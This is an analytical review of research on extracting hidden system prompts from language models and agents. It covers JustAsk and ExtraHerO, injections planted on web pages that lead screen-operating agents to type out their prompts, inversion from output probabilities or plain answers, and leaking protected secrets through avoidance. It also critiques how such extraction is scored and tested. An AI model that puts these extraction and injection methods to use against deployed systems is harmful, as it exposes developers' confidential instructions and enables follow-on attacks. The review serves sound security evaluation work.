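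The attackers often obtained little. Only one model, xAI's Grok, quoted its prompt, which xAI publishes anyway. Another 29% of models described specific rules in detail. The remaining 68% revealed little more than a name and some general principles about being helpful and harmless, which most people could have guessed.

A better test used five working products. Two were command-line programming assistants with public source code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The other three, Cursor's agent, Perplexity Sonar and GitHub's Copilot CLI, were closed. With 15 attempts on each product, JustAsk reached a mean similarity of 0.703, against 0.606 for Raccoon's hand-written catalogue and 0.503 for PLeak. JustAsk's scores ranged from 0.621 on Cursor to 0.872 on Gemini CLI, where Raccoon's catalogue scored 0.919. Adding that catalogue to JustAsk's options raised its mean to 0.724. The scores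 for the two open products are more trustworthy because the true prompts are in the source code. It isn't clear what Zheng and colleagues used as the true prompts for the three closed products.

They also measured how much each part of JustAsk contributes, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a prompt they knew. The scores are the best similarity reached within a given number of attempts:

| Method | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
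|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no strategies | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Request to reflect on guidelines only | 0.761 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| Strategies chosen at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| JustAsk | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

A plain request scored about 0.80 on the first attempt and beat JustAsk at three attempts. At ten attempts JustAsk was ahead, but random choice scored nearly as high. So variety helps, and JustAsk's selection rule mainly reduces the number of attempts needed. This helps an attacker who pays for every query or expects the provider to cut them off, though here it saved about five messages.

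These results cover one model and have no margins of error. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison between the full JustAsk and the same agent without its strategies on six other models, three times each. The full JustAsk scored higher on five, most clearly on Llama 4 Scout (0.92 against 0.73), and slightly lower on Mistral Large. Several of the other differences were about as large as the variation between repeats.

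### Longer prompts and hidden replies

A prompt of a thousand tokens is short by current standards, and many agents don't show their full output to anyone. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested what happens to older attacks under these conditions. They assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity:

| Level | What the prompt contains | Approximate length in tokens |
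|---|---|---|
| 1 | A role to play | 100 |
| 2 | A role, plus either output formats or tools | 250 |
| 3 | A role, formats, tools and multi-step logic | 500 |
| 4 | Everything in level 3, plus defences against extraction | 600 |
| 5 | Real commercial prompts, often with all of these | 4,000 or more |

GPT-4o wrote the prompts for the lower levels. The level 5 prompts came from commercial services and from public collections of leaked prompts, including Johnson's.

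An older attack that asks directly for the prompt became gradually less accurate from level 1 to level 5 on all five measures. Length is probably not the only reason, since level 4 adds defences and level 5 takes its prompts from a different source. Even the level 5 prompts are short compared with the longest ones in Johnson's collection.

Li and colleagues then had the model write its reasoning, tool calls and final answer in separate parts, and used a script to show the attacker only the final answer. The older attack did even worse, particularly at recovering the meaning of whole sentences. If a model discusses its instructions while reasoning and then declines to share them, an attacker who sees only the refusal learns much less than one who can read the full output.

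### ExtraHerO: rebuilding a prompt in sections

Li and colleagues designed their own attack, ExtraHerO, for these conditions. It starts from a template of what a system prompt usually contains, such as a role, a list of tools, a procedure and an output format. A first round of questions produces a rough draft of the target's prompt. The program then splits this draft into sections and works on them one at a time.

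Three language models share the work. The prober sends the target a question about the current section. The analyst reads the reply, updates the draft, and describes what still seems to be missing or wrong. Li and colleagues call this description a "text gradient" because, like a gradient in numerical optimisation, it indicates which way to go next. The prober uses the description to write the next question. Later questions include the finished sections, so the target sees more and more of its own instructions in the conversation and may treat the next request as a continuation.

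The evaluator decides when to stop. It tracks how many new words each round adds, relative to the draft before:

IG = (distinct words new in this draft) / (distinct words in the previous draft)

The program also measures how similar the advice in each text gradient is to the advice in the last one. If the advice has stopped changing and few new words are appearing, the section is probably finished. A draft of 200 distinct words that gains 10 more has an IG of 0.05, well under the best-performing cutoff of 0.15. If the advice has stopped changing but many new words are still appearing, the target is probably making things up, and the program starts again with a different approach.

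On a chatbot running GPT-4o, ExtraHerO's reconstructions scored 75 out of 100 for sentence-level similarity, compared with 63 for the best of five older attacks. Li and colleagues also had a language model list each prompt's structural keywords, meaning the names, technical terms and constraints that make it work. ExtraHerO recovered 31% of these keywords, and the best older attack recovered 20%.

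ExtraHerO did worse than direct requests on a measure of exact wording, because it reconstructs the content in different words. Its similarity scores were much more consistent, however, with a standard deviation of 10 points against 34 for direct requests, which probably obtain either the real text or nothing. An attacker who wants the exact words may do better to try a direct request first.

Most of the method's success comes from the loop of questions and written feedback. When Li and colleagues tested the parts separately, the loop alone raised sentence similarity from 29 to 75 and keyword recovery from 1% to 17%. Splitting the work into sections as well lowered keyword recovery to 14%, and adding the stopping and restarting rules then raised it to 21%.

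Li and colleagues mainly attacked GPT-4o because it follows complex instructions reliably. OpenAI released that model in May 2024, though, so developers have had more than two years to train newer models against extraction. Li and colleagues also did not compare ExtraHerO with JustAsk, LeakAgent or PLeak, so nobody can yet say which of the four is the strongest attack on a current system.

### Extraction through a web page

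The other targets were six agents that operate a phone, web browser or PC by looking at the screen and tapping, clicking and typing. Li and colleagues put the attacker's questions on a web page as visible text. These questions could induce an agent that read them to type its answer into the page, where the attacker could collect it.

| Agent | Platform | Sentence similarity, best older attack | Sentence similarity, ExtraHerO | Keywords recovered, best older attack | Keywords recovered, ExtraHerO |
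|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 74 | 82 | 0% | 77% |
| AppAgent | Phone | 65 | 83 | 7% | 33% |
| BrowserUse | Web | 72 | 86 | 27% | 27% |
| SeeAct | Web | 68 | 78 | 0% | 4% |
| Agent-S | PC | 64 | 87 | 9% | 35% |
| UFO | PC | 73 | 79 | 3% | 17% |

The similarity scores overstate how well the older attacks worked. Several attacks scored above 60 without recovering any keywords, so two texts can score in that range mostly because both describe a computer assistant. One of the older scores may also be a mistake, because all six published results for an attack called PRSA on SeeAct are identical to its results on MobileAgent.

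ExtraHerO's results also vary widely. It recovered most of the keywords from MobileAgent's prompt but only 4% from SeeAct's, which has very long tool descriptions that the reconstruction mostly left out. Long prompts may therefore be somewhat harder to steal, simply because there is more to copy.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a copy of each agent running on the extracted prompt behaved like the original on web tasks from a public collection. They report that, on average across the six agents, ExtraHerO improved on older attacks by 34.3% in how closely the copy's behavior matched the original's, and by 12.2% in the accuracy of the extracted text. Most of the older attacks failed completely at reproducing the agents' actions, even when the copy's written responses resembled the original's.

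### Does a stolen prompt help the next attack?

OWASP warns that an attacker can use a leaked prompt to write a better injection. Li and colleagues measured this effect by trying to make the GPT-4o chatbot print a fixed sentence in place of its normal answer. The injection worked 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% of the time with one extracted by ExtraHerO. Across the six agents, they report an average improvement of 30.5% over older extraction attacks on the same kind of test.

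The jump from 13% to 77% overstates the value of knowing the prompt, because Li and colleagues also changed the wording of the injection. The injection without the prompt used a crude, well-known formula that developers have trained models to resist. The one with the prompt used a different sentence and presented the extracted text as part of the message. Even output2prompt, a method that recovered only 0.3% of the structural keywords, raised the success rate to 41%. So 27 of the 63 percentage points came with text that was nearly useless as a copy, probably because the wording was new or because the text looked like instructions. The other 36 points may reflect real knowledge of the prompt. A fairer comparison would keep the wording fixed and replace the extracted prompt with one of similar length from an unrelated product.

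## How can a tester tell a real extracted prompt from an invented one?

A language model can write a convincing system prompt even if it was never given one. Models have probably read many leaked and published prompts in training, and developers also train them to describe themselves in stock terms such as "helpful" and "harmless". *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) warned that models write prompts about as well as people do, so an extracted text that looks right may still be invented.

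Asking for the prompt again can expose some inventions, because made-up details tend to change between answers. But a model that learned a description of itself in training can repeat it consistently even when it has no hidden prompt. Matching answers therefore show only that they have a common source, which could be the hidden prompt or the model's training.

An evaluator who knows the real prompt can compare it directly with the extracted text, but the result depends heavily on how they measure similarity.

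### Five ways to score a match

Exact match is the strictest measure. Zhang and colleagues count an extraction as exact if it contains every sentence of the real prompt, word for word. They check each sentence separately, so an extraction still counts if the model adds a chatty opening or list numbers, but not if it changes a single capital letter.

They therefore also use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series covers at least 90% of the real prompt, they count an approximate match. On one collection of 153 role-playing prompts, their attack on a small Llama 2 model achieved 14% exact matches but 77% approximate ones.

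Li and colleagues, who built the ExtraHerO attack, give an example in which ROUGE-L scores a wrong prompt far above an accurate one. The real prompt tells an agent to access a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise scheduled events. One imitation copies the sentence but makes the agent refuse all three tasks, and it scores 84.00 out of 100. Another describes the real tasks in different words and a different layout, and it scores 27.27.

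The 84.00 comes from simple counts. ROUGE-L splits the real sentence into 22 words (with "user's" as two) and the reversed one into 28. Every word of the real sentence except "should" appears in the reversed one in the same order, so they share 21:

recall = 21/22 = 95%

precision = 21/28 = 75%

ROUGE-L = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 84%

Zhang and colleagues use recall alone, so the reversed sentence would pass their 90% test. The example is contrived, since a model reciting its prompt is unlikely to insert refusals. A high ROUGE-L score across a thousand words is strong evidence of a real copy, because that much wording wouldn't match by chance. A low score is much weaker evidence that the text was invented.

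Semantic similarity handles paraphrase better, but it can give a text a high score just for being on the right topic. Li and colleagues show this with a prompt for a warehouse assistant that checks stock, predicts demand and reorders when supplies run low. One older attack obtained only a blank stock report and a request for a product code. This output revealed the assistant's output format but none of its procedure, yet it scored 83 out of 100, while ExtraHerO's full reconstruction scored 85.

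Structural keyword matching, which measures the share of the real prompt's structural keywords that appear in an extraction, separates those two results more clearly. The blank report scored 43% and ExtraHerO's version scored 100%. But ExtraHerO's version also gave the assistant duties concerning supplier reliability, quality control and regulatory compliance that the real prompt doesn't mention. These inventions didn't lower its score, because only missing keywords do. A tester who wants to detect invention should also measure how much of the extracted text the real prompt supports.

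The fifth measure, functional equivalence, compares behaviour rather than wording. Li and colleagues gave the same ten general questions to chatbots running on the real and extracted prompts and measured how similar the answers were. For agents, they also compared actions. Prompts extracted by most older attacks failed to reproduce the original agent's actions, even when the text output was similar. Li and colleagues attribute the similar text to the underlying model, which can interpret the task whatever its prompt.

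The model's default behavior affects such comparisons considerably. Zhang and colleagues set up 60 test services on six models, then guessed the model behind each by finding which one behaved most like the service when given the extracted prompt. They were right 72% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. A functional test therefore needs a baseline from the same model with no prompt. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that an extraction is real, because a competent rival could write an equivalent prompt from scratch.

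### JustAsk's 41 out of 41

All these measures except functional equivalence require the actual system prompt, which Zheng and colleagues lacked for most of the 41 models they attacked with JustAsk. They used a consistency score instead. They turned each reply into an embedding vector and measured the cosine similarity between two replies to the same strategy, then between replies to different strategies. The consistency score is the average of the two, and they counted 0.7 or more as a successful extraction. All 41 models passed, which is why they claim 100% success.

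The success rate depends on that threshold, falling to 90% at 0.75, 73% at 0.80, and 46% at 0.85. The lowest-scoring model got 0.715, just above the 0.7 cutoff. Zheng and colleagues say they chose 0.7 by looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts, but they don't explain how they knew which attempts had succeeded.

Some of the scores are also hard to explain. A consistency score needs at least two replies, but the log for MiniMax M2.1 shows a single request with no further validation, and the results list two scores for it. According to a caption in the paper, self-consistency was recorded for two models, but the table below it gives a value for all 41.

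A bigger problem is that Zheng and colleagues count all 41 extractions as successes, although 68% of them contained little beyond a name and general principles. Their example of a success compares two replies that name the model's maker, describe the model as helpful and honest, and state that it refuses harmful requests. The replies score 0.891, but almost any assistant would describe itself that way even with nothing in its context.

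Eleven of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer. StepFun's Step3 identified itself as a DeepSeek model under three strategies, as OpenAI's GPT-4 under another, and correctly under only one. Zheng and colleagues attribute such errors to training on other companies' model outputs. That explanation is probably right, but it undermines their claim to have extracted real system prompts. System prompts commonly begin by naming the model and its maker, and a model with that line in its context should rarely get it wrong, so these 11 either had no such line or weren't reporting it. They still count Step3 as a successful extraction, with a score of 0.770.

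The hardest target, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-codex, complied after 11 turns. By then, the attacker was asking for a complete template presented as a fictional example. The model may have based the template on its real instructions, or it may have made one up, as requested.

Some of the models may have had no hidden prompt to extract. Zheng and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' APIs. Customers normally supply the system prompt when they use these APIs, and Zheng and colleagues don't establish which providers added one of their own. Anthropic says that updates to the prompts for its chat product do not apply to its API, while Willison's experiment with the date suggests that OpenAI adds at least a line or two. When JustAsk attacked Claude Opus 4.5, the model described its principles but denied having a document it could quote, which may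 have been true.

### The reply, and the missing control

Zheng and colleagues checked in several ways whether the models were making things up. Their extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that xAI publishes, and it included the prompt's markup and details of a subscription product. Their extraction from one of Claude Code's subagents had a similarity of 0.94 to a prompt that other people had recovered by decompiling the software. In controlled runs with known prompts, consistency and accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.94.

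These checks are good evidence that JustAsk can recover real prompts from systems that have them. But every system tested was known to have one, so the checks can't show whether the consistency score would also be high when there is no prompt to find.

The way Zheng and colleagues built the known prompts also makes a match weaker evidence of extraction. At least for their controlled test of defences, they based the prompts on their own earlier extractions. Claude, for example, received a prompt based on what it had previously told them about itself. A model that ignored this prompt and described itself from training would still have matched it fairly well.

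Their remaining check is that the extracted prompts follow the structure described in earlier research. They report that 91% of the prompts contain explicit priority rules, but their full results table lists such rules for only 12 of the 41 models. In any case, a model trained on text about system prompts would invent one with the usual structure.

Running JustAsk on models with no system prompt would settle most of this. Zheng and colleagues class 23 of the 41 models as open-weight, so anyone with enough hardware can run them with the system prompt left empty, after checking that the software doesn't insert a default one. A consistency score of 0.7 or higher is evidence of a real prompt only if these models score below 0.7 in that test.

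The value of a pass depends on the ratio between two rates:

P(pass | prompt) / P(pass | no prompt)

If 95% of models with a prompt pass a test and 5% of those without one do, a pass multiplies the odds that the prompt is real by 19. If 90% of those without a prompt pass, it multiplies the odds by only 1.06, which is almost no evidence. Zheng and colleagues have evidence about the pass rate for models with a prompt, but none about the rate for models without one.

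A tester could run a second control on the extracted texts by scoring each one against the prompts of unrelated systems. Grok's score of 0.89 would be much stronger evidence of a real extraction if the same text scored 0.5 against Claude Code's prompt than if it scored 0.85. The tester could also compare extractions from different models with each other. Many pairs would probably pass the 0.7 threshold, because most of the extractions consist of the same general principles.

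In 2023, Zhang and colleagues handled agreement more carefully by training a small model to estimate how much of the real prompt an extraction contained, given the other extractions from the same target. This estimator learned which kinds of agreement indicate accuracy from 16,000 extractions with known answers. When its confidence was at least 90%, it was right more than 90% of the time on most of the models they plotted, and 80% of the time on the weakest. However, its targets all had prompts too, so it would need new examples without prompts before anyone could use it on a bare API.

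### Adversarial utility

An inaccurate extraction can still be dangerous if it contains the one fact an attacker needs. Li and colleagues therefore propose measuring adversarial utility, the success rate of a later attack with the stolen prompt minus its success rate without it:

Adversarial utility = ASR(with extracted prompt) − ASR(without)

ASR stands for attack success rate. The injection test on the GPT-4o chatbot gave these results:

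| Source of the extracted prompt | Keywords recovered | Injection success | Adversarial utility (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.3% | 40.7% | 27.3 |
| PRSA | 4.8% | 52.7% | 39.3 |
| Direct request | 16.5% | 54.0% | 40.7 |
| RememberTheStart | 20.0% | 66.7% | 53.3 |
| T-GPS | 10.4% | 70.7% | 57.3 |
| ExtraHerO | 30.9% | 76.7% | 63.3 |

The utility column shows the difference between the published success rates. Li and colleagues write that even the weakest extraction added 6.67 points, but by their own figures it added 27.3. The change in the injection's wording inflates all of these values.

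Comparisons between the extraction methods are fairer because they all used the same injection wording. Utility generally rises with keyword recovery, though T-GPS recovered half as many keywords as RememberTheStart and had slightly higher utility. ExtraHerO leads T-GPS by six points. The percentages are consistent with 150 trials per method. If that is the number and the trials are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about ten points, so the lead could be chance.

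The test on agents had a better design. Both versions of the injection used nearly the same words to tell the agent to stop its task, but the version with the stolen prompt named a specific command from the extracted text, so any gain comes mostly from knowing that command. Li and colleagues report large gains overall but a drop on BrowserUse, one of the web agents.

Adversarial utility measures harm, so it can't establish that a text is authentic. Even output2prompt's nearly useless copy scored 27 points.

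### Is a known prompt in use?

A developer who suspects a rival of copying its prompt already knows the text but can't see whether the rival's product uses it. Levin and colleagues proposed a statistical test for this, Prompt Detective, in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025). In *Don't Change My View* (2025), Kröger and Barkett describe the method and apply it to the question of whether a company has changed a chatbot's prompt to promote a religious or political view.

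The tester puts the same questions to the suspect service and to a reference model running the known prompt, and collects k answers to each question from both. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector. The tester averages the vectors for each system and calculates the cosine similarity between the two averages.

The tester can't interpret this similarity without knowing how much it varies by chance. To find out, the tester mixes the 2k answers for each question, deals them at random into two new groups of k, and recalculates the similarity. The tester repeats this many times, and the p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a similarity as low as the original or lower. If 10 of 1,000 shuffles do, p is 0.01, which is below the usual limit of 0.05, so the tester concludes that the prompts differ.

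Kröger and Barkett ran seven experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. In total, the test flagged 444 of 454 changed prompts (98%) and 5 of 196 unchanged ones (3%). It worked even when the new prompt told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not mention it, and the questions were only about politics in general.

Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt can make the test report a difference. A thief who edits the prompt lightly, or runs it on another model, would therefore probably escape detection. An accuser also has the problem that the test can show that two prompts differ but not that they are the same. If it finds no difference, the tester may just have collected too few answers. The accuser's case would be stronger if the test distinguished the rival's service from several slightly altered versions of the prompt but not from the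 original.

For the same reason, the test would reject most of JustAsk's extractions even if they were accurate paraphrases. It could still help determine whether a hosted model has a hidden prompt at all. A tester could compare the hosted version of an open-weight model with a local copy running on an empty prompt. If the two versions show no difference across many answers, any hidden prompt has little effect on those questions. A difference would be harder to interpret, since the host may have compressed the model or changed its settings.

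### Marker strings

Testers who write the prompt themselves can plant a marker in it that a model couldn't produce by chance. *ContextLeak*, a paper on auditing private example data (not the paper of the same name on malicious tools), uses three kinds: random hexadecimal characters, rare words, and false statements, such as the claim that the sun rises in the west. A random string is the best proof of a leak because nobody could guess it. But it is lost if the model paraphrases the prompt, whereas a false statement should survive paraphrase and translation.

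A search for a marker also has to find disguised copies. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) plants 16-character secrets by fine-tuning the model, but its scoring rule would work as well for secrets in a prompt. The rule deletes everything except letters and digits from the output before looking for the secret, so spaces or hyphens between the characters don't hide it. It also decodes any suitable text from base64, a common encoding, and searches again. The rule would still miss a secret that was spelled backwards or had its capitals changed.

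A marker word planted in the system prompt proves a leak if it appears in a reply, but its absence is only weak evidence that nothing leaked. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested two open-source security tools, Vigil and Rebuff, which put a marker at the start of the system prompt and check replies for it. With default settings, neither tool detected any of the prompt leaks in the experiments. The researchers suspect that the models did not treat the marker as part of their instructions and so left it out when reciting them. A tester could avoid this by putting the marker inside a rule, for example as the name of a department that handles refunds.

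Markers can also help prove that a prompt was copied. *PromptCOS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a few specially chosen tokens to a prompt so that a secret question makes the model repeat a set phrase. The owner asks a suspect product the question and searches the answer for the phrase. On average, the outputs were 99.3% similar to the expected phrase, and the added tokens lowered the prompt's accuracy on ordinary tasks by at most 0.6%. To discourage removal, the method also alters some of the original tokens so that the prompt works badly without the added ones.

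The owner needs access to the model's weights to choose these tokens, so the method can't protect prompts written for closed models such as GPT or Claude. Yang and colleagues also assume that a thief will change the stolen prompt very little. That is reasonable if the thief obtained the file, but JustAsk and ExtraHerO mostly return paraphrases, which would probably not preserve the tokens.

### A test protocol

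A sound test starts with prompts that the evaluator wrote and never published. They should be as long as real prompts, include tools and procedures, and contain arbitrary details that a model could not guess, such as an odd refund limit. Some of these details can serve as markers of a real extraction. The evaluator should run the prompts inside the same software as the real product, because an agent that hides its reasoning may leak less than the model alone.

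A tester should also run every attack against the same model with no system prompt and with an unrelated one. The person or program scoring the results should not know which setup produced each one. The tester can then use these controls to set the passing threshold, for example so that no more than one in twenty runs with no system prompt passes.

Models answer differently each time, so testers need several fresh conversations for each prompt. In one of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons, an agent's similarity scores on Llama 4 Scout had a standard deviation of 0.15 over just three repeats. They also report the best score within a set number of attempts, but a real attacker doesn't have the true prompt to compare against and can't tell which attempt was best. The evaluator should make the attacker choose its final answer before scoring, and score only that answer.

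The attacker should know about any defence and be free to change its approach after a refusal. Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of the attacks in their test were designed to get around their defence, so the test provides little evidence of how the defence would perform against a determined opponent. The report should state how many queries the attacker had, since an attack that fails after 20 might succeed after 2,000.

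Finally, each result needs a confidence interval. JustAsk reported success on 41 out of 41 models. A method that worked on 93% of models would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty, since 0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05. The result therefore supports a true rate of at least 93%, with 95% confidence, provided that the 41 are a fair sample and every pass is a real extraction. With the threshold at 0.85, 19 of the 41 pass and the 95% interval runs from about 32% to 61%, so the choice of threshold matters far more here than sampling error.

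By the same arithmetic, an evaluator needs a control group of 59 models without a prompt, none of which pass, to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such models would pass (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Running 59 conversations with one model is not enough, because they show only how that model behaves.

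## What can be inferred from answers that never quote the hidden text?

Inversion reconstructs a prompt from a model's ordinary answers or output probabilities. Because the attacker never asks for the instructions and the answers don't quote them, the attack avoids both refusals and filters that search replies for the prompt's wording.

### Working back from probabilities

Before choosing each token, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in Meta's Llama 2. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how much information these probabilities retain about the preceding text. They replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the probabilities at later points with those for the original passage. Far past the changed word, the likely tokens could have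 almost the same probabilities as before, but small differences remained among the unlikely ones.

To interpret these differences, they trained a second model, an inverter, on 2.33 million known prompts. They ran each prompt through Llama 2 and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They took the logarithms of these probabilities, split them into 42 blocks, and converted each block into a vector of the size that T5, a small language model from Google, uses for a word. T5 then learned to write the original prompt from these 42 vectors.

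The inverter exactly recovered 27% of the prompts held back from training on the base version of Llama 2 and 23% on the chat version. Hand-written extraction requests recovered none exactly from the chat version. However, these prompts were short because the inverter could handle at most 64 tokens. Exact recovery from the chat version also fell to 8% on a separate set of coding requests. An inverter works much better on the model it was trained on than on others. One trained on the smallest Llama 2 chat model scored 76 out of 100 for token overlap on that model and 43 on the largest.

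*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by using the probabilities for many successive tokens of the reply, because some parts of a prompt may not affect the reply until later. Its method, PILS, recovered 51% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat. On the coding requests it recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier inverter. With the same settings for both models, exact recovery was 45% on Llama 2 Chat and 33% on the newer Llama 3 Instruct, perhaps because Meta trained the newer model more thoroughly.

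PILS can handle so many lists because most of each list is redundant. A model first computes a vector h with a few thousand entries. It then scores each token i as wᵢ·h, where wᵢ is a fixed vector for that token, and turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Subtracting the log probability of one reference token r cancels that sum:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ)·h

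Each token therefore gives one linear equation in h. Once an attacker has as many independent equations as h has entries, the remaining probabilities add no information. The attacker doesn't know the vectors wᵢ, so they recover h only in a scrambled form, but the scrambling is always the same and the inverter learns to interpret it.

### Why hiding probabilities helps

A service can show only the text, or the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens. Either choice hides the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which contain much of the information. When Morris and colleagues blanked out parts of the list of probabilities, their inverter did poorly until they had restored almost all of it. This fits Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that attackers who saw token probabilities needed about a tenth as many queries as those who didn't.

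Hiding some of the token probabilities may not be enough if developers can add a bias that makes a chosen token more likely, as some services allow. An attacker can search for the smallest bias that makes the token the top choice. This bias equals the gap between the token's log probability and that of the usual top choice. Repeating the search for every token recovers the whole list, but takes hundreds of thousands of queries. PILS needs far fewer queries because it uses only some of the probabilities. Nazir and colleagues estimate that about 4,600 would be enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has 100,277 tokens.

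A provider gains most by withholding both the probabilities and the bias control. Morris and colleagues went further, writing that the only foolproof protection was to return only text and always choose the most likely token, so that repeated queries give the same reply. This now looks too optimistic for system prompts, since an attacker can ask different questions instead of repeating one.

### output2prompt: 64 ordinary answers

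Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, showed that text alone is enough for a rough reconstruction. Their method, output2prompt, works in four steps:

1. They collected the names and descriptions of 26,000 custom assistants from OpenAI's GPT Store and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt of about 200 tokens for each.
2. They put four ordinary questions to a model running each prompt, such as what users could ask it. Each answer listed 16 short items, so every prompt produced 64 pieces of text.
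3. They trained T5 on 25,000 of these prompts to write the prompt from the 64 pieces. T5 encodes each piece separately, because comparing every word with every other word across all the pieces takes far more memory and improves the result only slightly.
4. To attack a new assistant, they ask it the same four questions and give the answers to T5.

Training took four hours on one graphics processor. The table shows how the inverter performed, without further training, on three sets of system prompts. BLEU measures how many short runs of words two texts share. The last column shows the share of reconstructions that GPT-4o rated as likely to produce outputs similar to those of the original prompt.

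| Test prompts | Semantic similarity | BLEU | Judged equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, written like the training prompts | 98.1 | 36.8 | 99% |
| Real GPT Store prompts | 89.9 | 6.4 | 66% |
| Public role-playing prompts | 83.9 | 2.1 | 77% |

The similarity scores overstate how closely the guesses match the real prompts. When Morris and colleagues used the same embedding model, GPT-3.5's guesses scored 78 despite sharing almost no wording with the real prompts, so scores are useful only above roughly that level. The first row's score also benefits from GPT-3.5 having written both the training and test prompts to the same template.

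The length of the hidden prompt also limits reconstruction. Output2prompt condensed prompts averaging 433 tokens into reconstructions averaging 204. Current commercial prompts are far longer, and in ExtraHerO's tests, output2prompt recovered almost none of the structural keywords.

Later methods need less data. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) uses five outputs and no training. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Inv²A, which uses the target model to write the reconstruction and trains only a small encoder to convert answers into that model's internal representation. Inv²A beat earlier inverters by 4.77 BLEU points on average and matched them with 80% less training data. But it requires the target's weights, so it can't attack closed models. In the same tests, output2prompt recovered none of 500 synthetic system prompts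 exactly.

### What inversion recovers

Inversion works well for recovering the parts of a hidden prompt that shape most answers, such as the assistant's task, subject, tone, and any rule it always follows. That may be almost all a rival needs to imitate a product.

Reconstruction does badly on exact strings. Morris and colleagues' inverter turned a question about Steinbeck, *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize into one about Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer, keeping the structure but getting every name wrong. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov warn that output2prompt may also fail to reproduce worked examples in a prompt. Reconstruction also misses rules that ordinary questions don't trigger. If a prompt tells an assistant to act as a historian until the user types a certain keyword, and as a futurist afterwards, the reconstruction contains only the historian role.

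Fairoze and colleagues found that a random access code often influences an assistant's answers if the developer has told the model to protect it. This is unexpected because the code has nothing to do with the assistant's work, so it should be almost impossible to recover from the answers.

### The number a model avoids

Their attacker begins by practising on the public version of a model. The attacker writes a confidentiality instruction, inserts a number, sets the model some routine tasks, and repeats this with many other numbers. Since the attacker chose the numbers, the replies come with known answers and can train a decoder. The attacker then sends routine tasks to the victim's assistant and looks for the secret s that makes the replies most probable:

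ŝ = the s that maximises P(r₁ | p₁, s) × P(r₂ | p₂, s) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, s)

Here pᵢ is the i-th task and rᵢ is the reply. The attacker sees only text, without token probabilities.

Fairoze and colleagues tested two models each from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families. For each model, they drew 1,000 random secrets of one, two, four and eight digits and, for each secret, collected ten replies to each of 18 tasks. Most of the decoders were small language models, which they tested on a tenth of the secrets.

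The best decoders identified every two-digit test secret on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, which a random guess gets right one time in 10,000, they identified 82% on Opus and 44% on Gemini. With eight-digit secrets on Gemini, they got the first digit right every time and 41% of individual digits overall, compared with 10% by chance. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked the least, with no measurable leakage at four digits or more.

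These are the best cases across all the tasks and several decoders. The leak was largest when the task was to list random numbers with as many digits as the secret, and close to zero for stories, recipes and conversation. Repeatedly asking somebody's email assistant for random two-digit numbers would be unusual, even if each request is harmless.

The likely explanation is that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it. Fairoze and colleagues call this suppression and measure it as

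suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

where P(secret) is how often the protected value appears among the N-digit numbers the model writes, and 10⁻ᴺ is how often it would appear by chance. A model that never writes the number scores 1.

A model can reveal a secret number by avoiding it. Suppose, to simplify, that the secret is one of 100 two-digit values and the model picks evenly from the other 99. After 200 numbers, about 13 of those 99 will also be missing by chance. After 1,000, the chance that even one of them is missing is about 0.4%, so the missing value is almost certainly the secret. Real models pick some numbers more often than others, so the attacker needs a decoder trained on that model. For longer secrets, the attacker can work out the first digit, ask for numbers that start with it, and continue from there. This raised full recovery of four-digit secrets on Opus from 44% to 82%,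 but on Gemini it did worse than fixed tasks.

Further tests support this explanation. When the context also held unprotected numbers of the same length, decoders recovered the protected number far more often than chance on four of six models, but recovered the unprotected numbers at about the chance rate on all six. Across the eight models, leakage also rose with suppression (rank correlation 0.95), although this mostly reflects the difference between models that leak and models that don't.

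Surprisingly, the decoder read 64% of digits on Opus when the instruction was a long, formal confidentiality policy, but only 5% when it was a short request to keep the number private. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily whatever the wording. The 5% figure is below the 10% that guessing would achieve, and the decoder had trained only on replies produced under a different instruction, so one trained on the short wording might do better. But Fairoze and colleagues also measured suppression directly and found almost none under the casual wordings, which supports their view that forceful instructions make the leak worse.

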